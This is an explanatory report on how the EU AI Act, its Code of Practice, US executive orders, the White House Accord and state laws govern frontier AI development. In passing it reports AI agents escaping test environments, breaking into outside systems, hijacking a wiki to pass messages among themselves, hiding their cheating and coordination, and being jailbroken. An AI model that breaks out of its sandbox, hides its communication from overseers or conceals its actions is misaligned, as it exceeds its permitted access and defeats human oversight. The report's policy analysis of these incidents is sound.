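Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025 to make the Act's general duties workable. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must satisfy the Commission by other means.

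Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*).

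The safety chapter turns Article 55 into a series of steps. A developer first writes a framework that explains which systemic risks it will look for, how it will measure them and how much risk it will accept, usually defined by tiers of capability. It then tests the model and compares the results with the tiers to determine whether each risk is acceptable. Signatories promise to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess it again.

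Suppose a developer sets a hypothetical limit under which a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards once it completes half of a set of difficult cyberattacks. A model that completes 40% passes, while one that completes 60% fails at first. The developer may then add a filter that blocks most attacks, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. A second developer could write a different test or set the limit at 80% and release its model without the filter, and both companies would have followed the procedure.

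The developer therefore initially decides what is unacceptable. The AI Office receives the developer's framework and its report on the model and can question both, but the developer can proceed without the Office's approval. To impose a different judgement, the Commission would have to use its powers under the Act, and it would have to evaluate the model before requiring mitigation measures.

The promise could still arguably restrain developers, because it covers development as well as release and may therefore require a developer to stop training. A developer must also put its limits in writing before it knows how a model will perform, so quietly moving a limit to fit a finished model would leave a record. The AI Office can compare the frameworks of rival companies and ask why one accepts what another rejects. If it used these comparisons to insist on a common minimum, the Code would begin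 to resemble the common rule in Gan's model, under which no developer gains by being less careful.

Without that pressure, the incentives described in the previous section also affect which limits developers choose. A developer that sets strict limits may lose ground to a rival that sets loose ones. Anthropic's position shows how much room the Code's wording leaves. Since February, its own policy has been not to pause if it lacks a significant lead, yet as a signatory it has promised not to proceed when systemic risk is unacceptable. It can keep both commitments if its criteria for acceptable risk allow it to continue. At present, the safety chapter is mainly a procedure that developers apply to themselves, though a regulator can intervene later. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that procedure well, but the company did not attribute the decision to the Code.

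### Models still in testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic agents that entered three organisations' systems were all taking part in internal tests. Whether the AI Act covers such events is disputed. The answer affects scaling in general, because developers compete mostly before release.

The Commission told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier made a narrower claim in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, saying that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffered a loss of control that affected the EU's internal market. Enforcement at that stage therefore seems to depend on an accident having already happened, even if the duties apply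 throughout training.

The Act's wording gives opponents of this view a good deal of support. Article 2(8), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Recital 25* in the preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research and testing, so a developer does not need a purely scientific purpose to qualify.

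Four members of the European Parliament read the law this way and warn that it leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also consider testing outside the Act's scope. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, and that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

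The Commission can cite other provisions to argue that the Act applies before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The duty of notification can arise before training is complete, which would be odd if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this gives the Commission less support than it seems to, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, not for an agent's escape from a closed test.

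The texts are easier to reconcile for a model that its developer eventually sells. Pandit told AFP that a developer must have dealt with the safety risks before its model goes on sale. In practice, a company that intends to sell in Europe would have to assess risks during training, because it could not reconstruct that work afterwards. The exemption in Article 2(8) also ends once the model is on the market, so a developer could not easily rely on the exemption for new tests of a released model. The texts are harder to reconcile for a model that never goes on sale, or one that escapes a year before its release.

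Internal use makes the boundary still less clear. Apollo Research, a British group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model internally, but not to training or experiments before any deployment. The European Commission's earlier *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this. When a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model generally counts as placed on the market. The Commission makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased frontier model for its own research in Europe might therefore have to comply. The case for applying the Act would be much weaker if the work took place entirely in California and nobody in the EU used the results.

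The Commission bases its enforcement on its 2025 guidelines, which include a section on the life cycle of a model. It acknowledges in them that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until a case reaches the court, a developer resisting an order about an unreleased model has a serious argument, and the Commission has a reason to prefer a settlement. The Act's wording favors the critics if the model has not been deployed in any way, but the Commission once the developer has put it to use.

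### Enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's incidents before making them public, according to *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Reuters report in Financial Express. The first formal step followed in August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Lawyers writing on Mondaq give the date as 29 August and describe the requests as legally binding. Mätzler's date seems more reliable, because his firm represents providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday, unless the Office sent two batches.

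The difference over the title matters more because it affects whether companies had to answer. The Mondaq article explains that providers of certain AI systems may ignore a "simple" request, although they risk a fine if they give a misleading reply. It describes no such option for general-purpose models. Under Article 101, a provider of such a model can be fined for ignoring a request, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* also reports that refusal is itself punishable. The companies therefore probably had to reply, whatever the letter was titled.

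The often-reported figure of more than 30 EU requests overstates the EU's safety enforcement. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. A separate set, to developers of the most advanced models, asked about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that the Office should not devote all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

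In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. In Lisbon a few weeks later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said more cautiously that the first actions were always requests for information and that investigations were possible. This suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

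ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that on Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen, who announced the step, said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

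Two of OpenAI's incidents show how uneven the reporting has been. In May its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this incident, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not disclose when. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case fits neither category well. If the critics are right about testing, OpenAI may also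 have had no legal duty to report what an unreleased model did.

No fine had become public by early December 2026, nor had any order to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission had used its powers to demand information and had received answers, but there is no evidence that any developer changed a training plan or a release date as a result. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence before it acts. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and most of that period has now passed.

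The Office's size limits what it can do. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people were working on AI safety in the spring, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported 36 in the Office's evaluation unit. In late July the Commission announced 38 additional staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Benifei and Pandit both consider the staff far too small. Access to models is also a problem. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

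### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

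The delay did not apply to frontier models. Enforcement began on 2 August as planned, and the Commission's consolidated text, which marks every passage the Omnibus amended, shows no change to the threshold in Article 51 or the power to withdraw a model in Article 93. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the original Act provided, but this matters little for the frontier because developers replace their leading models so quickly.

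The Commission's powers over products built on these models have grown. The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Under a new Article 75a, the Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people during an investigation, according to the Mondaq article. This gives it another way to learn how a developer works, though only through a system the Act covers.

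Virkkunen sees no need for further rules on agents. She said in June that the Act's technology-neutral provisions already covered agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Commission has kept to that position since the later Hugging Face intrusion. After Amodei's essay in September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

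### Pacing and catching up

In her annual address to the European Parliament in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a slower pace of frontier AI development (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She proposed bringing the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology, and argued that the AI Act put Europe in a position to shape global efforts. She set no limit on speed or compute, and the Commission has not proposed a law that would set one.

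On 30 November, von der Leyen said that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models" and needed to move faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She called access to the most advanced models a question of geopolitical power and warned that dependence on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". Seven planned "gigafactories", which are large computing centres, are meant to let companies train advanced models in Europe. A blueprint for industry that she received the same day proposes raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15%. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that the Commission had planned the blueprint for March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was developing so quickly.

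The two aims do not have to conflict. Much of the blueprint concerns the use of AI in hospitals, factories and farms, which does not require Europe to train the world's most capable model. A European developer could also follow strict safety rules while catching up with American developers. In a speech on 3 December, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control alongside faster adoption, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports.

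Catching up and pacing conflict where Europe tries to reach the frontier. Another well-funded developer would compete for the same prize, which in Gan's main case speeds up the race. A government that wants its own companies to catch up also has less reason to enforce a rule that would slow them, unless the rule slows the leaders more. The blueprint lists simpler regulation among its conditions for success. The Commission has so far set dates and computing targets for catching up, but for pacing it has only proposed a meeting.

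## What has the US federal executive done?

Unlike the EU, which has the AI Act, the United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so federal policy has come mostly from the president and the agencies under him. Presidents set much of it by executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies. An order can bind a company only where an existing statute gives an agency power over that company, and the next president can revoke the order.

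### From a reporting duty to deregulation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training run, the measures protecting the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The example model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold, nearly three times as many as it was trained on. Developers above the threshold did not need approval, so they could train as fast as before. Most of the order was addressed to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, classifies the order as applying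 mainly to government and marks it as defunct.

Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, and his administration began making AI easier to build. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three orders that came with the AI Action Plan that July. One speeds up approval of data centres, and another promotes exports of American AI. The third requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy and ideological neutrality. None of the orders slows training, and faster approval of data centres helps companies scale.

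Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 imposes no requirements on AI developers and aims to free them from duties that states impose. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Progress has been slow. The National Law Review found in the spring of 2026 that the task force existed but that the Commerce Department had not finished its list of onerous laws.

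The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, a four-page set of recommendations to Congress that places no obligations on anyone. It wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", enforced by existing agencies instead of a new AI regulator. According to AP, its main requests were that Congress protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these would limit which models a developer can train or how fast.

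### The clearance proposal and what became of it

Claude Mythos Preview, the unreleased Anthropic model that could find long-hidden flaws in widely used software, changed the discussion. According to the National Law Review, press reports in early May indicated that the administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to review by the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before it can be sold. A rule modeled on that review would have let the government block the release of any model it covered.

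No such rule has appeared. On 22 May, Politico published a draft order that proposed a 90-day window for government access to advanced models. Trump was due to sign it that month but held off after industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to Craig McDonogh, founder of an advisory firm, in PPC Land (2026). On 2 June he signed a lighter version. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the window had been cut to about a month.

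Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and choose with officials which trusted partners will receive it early.

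Under the order, the access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Axios' *AI+ Government* instead describes the window as coming before public release, which is later. Because the window depends on the partner release date, a developer that staggers its launches would show the model to the government sooner. The developer could run its own final tests during the same weeks, so the access need not delay release.

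A threshold based on measured capability has an advantage over a compute threshold because a developer cannot escape it by finding a way to train with less compute. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance for development or release.

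Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called Trump's order an important step, Fortune (2026) reports, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it with some criticism. PPC Land says the order follows the same logic as Biden's, because both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does. But Biden's order required developers to report on training, while Trump's lets them choose whether to share a model that is close to release.

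### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went well beyond what the voluntary framework allowed and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models it had launched earlier that week, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside the United States or abroad. A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), says that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone.

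Officials appear to have worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which rival models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. The government has not published its evidence or the order, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

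Lawyers have had to infer the legal basis for the Anthropic order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The department can use that law to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the Anthropic order the first known export-control action of its kind. The Anthropic order did not contradict the June executive order, whose disclaimer covers only the voluntary framework and does not limit the department's powers under other statutes.

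The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after talks with Anthropic. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, adds that the department had let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, but Anthropic kept selling its older models. The order did not forbid training, but it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which may have hampered the company's research. Nobody has published an estimate of that effect.

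The same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, CNA reports, and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. This is good evidence of restraint, because the government prompted a company to change its release plan. The request had no stated legal force, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI probably had to consider that an order might follow a refusal. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

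The administration had therefore given up on a written clearance rule and then obtained something like clearance in two individual cases. Such orders or requests can take effect within hours, which is useful in an emergency. But developers cannot plan around them, because they do not know what would trigger the next one or what would satisfy the officials. They also get no guidance on how to train the next model. Anthropic itself argued for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

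Anthropic had already faced federal pressure to loosen its limits. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it insisted on safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label threatened its sales to federal agencies. One federal judge has paused the designation, while an appeals court refused to do so in a separate case, according to News Anyway. The order to withdraw two models whose limits looked too weak came within four months of the designation.

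### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the only federal office that regularly tests frontier models. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after public release. The National Law Review reports that CAISI began signing further voluntary agreements in 2026. They cover unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons.

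CAISI cannot order a developer to postpone a release. If its testers find a serious problem a week before launch, they can tell the developer, which may fix the fault, delay the model or release it anyway. A warning can still influence that decision, because a developer that ignored it would have trouble justifying the release after an accident, and because CAISI's parent department has shown that it can cut off a model by other means. That threat is indirect, though, and there is no public evidence that CAISI's findings led to the June order.

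CAISI's position is also uncertain. The June executive order gives it no role in the new framework and assigns the classified tests to the security agencies. CAISI had announced its latest agreements shortly before the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials had instructed it to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order.

### The White House Accord

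By September the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the name change places no obligations on them.

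Under the accord, each company promises four things, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026): robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do, a team to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the team. The auditors are to assess whether models work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the companies will try to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

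These promises directly address the summer's failures. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment in June might have found the weakness that its agents used in July. But the promises don't cover how fast a company may train, and each company hires its own auditor. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* finds no sign that it has legal force.

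The accord may acquire some legal force in court. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a model caused damage after its developer had skipped an audit, the victim's lawyers could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Such a case could take years, and a judge might well reject the argument.

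On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will set up its controls, so the auditing had not begun in early December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. The companies will write these standards themselves, just as they set their own risk limits under the EU's Code of Practice, but the accord gives no regulator legal powers to challenge weak standards.

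### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. His vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

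At its first official meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

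The Force's leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the vice-chair from the Pentagon, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Reporting is voluntary for now. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require it, and the Force's report to Trump is also to cover the consequences of excessive regulation.

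Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, as financial risk models did between banks and regulators. He may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers can fine or expel its members, and it answers to a government commission with its own powers. An AI body with similar sanctions could in principle set one pace for every member, which would remove much of the reason to race. Without sanctions, it would depend on the goodwill of the company with most to gain from leaving. Any agreement on pace might also need protection from competition law.

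The Justice Department has created its own task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the founding memorandum, which mainly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The task force must also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It poses little legal risk to a developer that trains quickly and obeys existing law.

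### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer powers. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into the leading AI developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The likely legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition. Section 6(b) lets the agency demand information from companies without first accusing them of a breach.

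The FTC already applies consumer-protection law to companies' claims about the accuracy and safety of their AI products, according to the National Law Review. If a developer told customers that it tested its agents in sealed environments, knowing that the environments were not sealed, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Such a case would make a company's safety promises more reliable, but it might also lead developers to promise less. Developing AI quickly is not in itself unfair or deceptive, so the inquiry could slow a developer only indirectly, perhaps through a settlement that required better safeguards before further tests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Force, so the Force's warnings carry some weight that its charter does not give them.

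### The case for staying first

The administration's two main arguments are economic growth and national security. The June executive order attributes America's lead to its talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". AP reports that Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market. On security, the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) describes unchallenged global leadership in AI as a "national security imperative". In an ABC News report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*, Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that leads can deal better with threats from its adversaries. China is the main rival, although the two governments agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI.

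Mythos Preview lends this argument some support. Because an American company built the model first, it could give banks and software companies time to repair their systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. The June order extends this idea with a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of software flaws and wider access to frontier models for organizations such as rural hospitals and local utilities. If a Chinese developer had reached that capability first, American defenders might have learned of the flaws from an attack. A rule that slowed only American companies would make that outcome more likely.

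The argument works less well for accidents. Being first helps against an adversary who would misuse a powerful model, but it does not help a developer control its own model. OpenAI was a leading developer when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the next failure of that kind will probably also come from a leading company. Trump has avoided the problem by calling warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times reports. His officials have been less dismissive. They forced the withdrawal of two models and asked for a third to be delayed.

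Critics mostly attack the reliance on self-policing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, so voluntary checks may weaken as the need for them grows. Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks technology billionaires cannot be trusted to police themselves.

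Self-policing can fail even if the companies are trustworthy. An honest auditor may convince a company's board that its new model is unsafe, but the accord does not assure the directors that a rival with the same audit result would wait.

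## What do US state laws and the bills in Congress add?

The White House Accord commits only the companies that signed it, and nobody can enforce it. State laws are compulsory, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for frontier developers. All the large American developers do business in those states. Members of Congress want to replace these laws or build on them, and some of their bills would let federal officials stop a model's development.

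### The state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state official can halt a training run or block a release.

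New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. New York has no power to halt training or release either.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws but is the only one that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker had not yet signed it when the firm wrote in June, but by late July the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed it among state statutes. An auditor can discover that a developer is ignoring its own framework, which is hard to tell from the published version, but the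 audit requirement alone does not let the state stop a training run.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither version would have limited training.

California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents are not known to have hurt anyone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating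 and coordination. Because the test was about hacking rather than deception, OpenAI might have had to report this behaviour under the second rule.

### The dispute over preemption

Technology companies want one national standard, and several Republicans have tried to give them one by overriding state laws. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

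The administration then tried to achieve the same result without Congress, starting with the December 2025 executive order that created the Justice Department's litigation task force. It also lobbied against HB 286, a Utah bill by Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill resembled SB 53. It used the same compute threshold and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session.

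In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 law that mainly regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as replying that the agency has no such authority. No court had ruled on the dispute by late November.

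Congress does have the authority, and on 4 June 2026 Representatives Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would have used it, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while still letting states regulate how people use AI. Large developers would have faced federal versions of the state duties, including an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

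Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would make the states' present rules the most anyone could require, however much the technology changed. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. LawAI, a legal research group, also opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

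Keith reports that Matt Schruers, whose trade association represents technology companies, argues that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses most and may lead some to withdraw services from states where compliance is difficult. This is a reasonable concern about AI regulation in general, but it applies much less to frontier laws, because a company that trains above 10^26 operations and earns over $500 million a year can afford to file similar reports in three states.

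Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would block state rules on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The preemption has no end date. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also stop states from creating licensing systems that, to reduce catastrophic risk, require developers to obtain certification or other approval before they train or release a model. A plain limit on training compute seems to fall outside all three areas, though developers would surely contest it.

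On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Illinois could then demand stricter audits than Congress did, and another state could create a power to block releases. Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and that is not obvious when one state requires faster reporting and another requires better audits. The full text had not appeared by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

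### Bills that go beyond disclosure

Three proposals would let the federal government intervene in development or operation. They differ in what must happen first:

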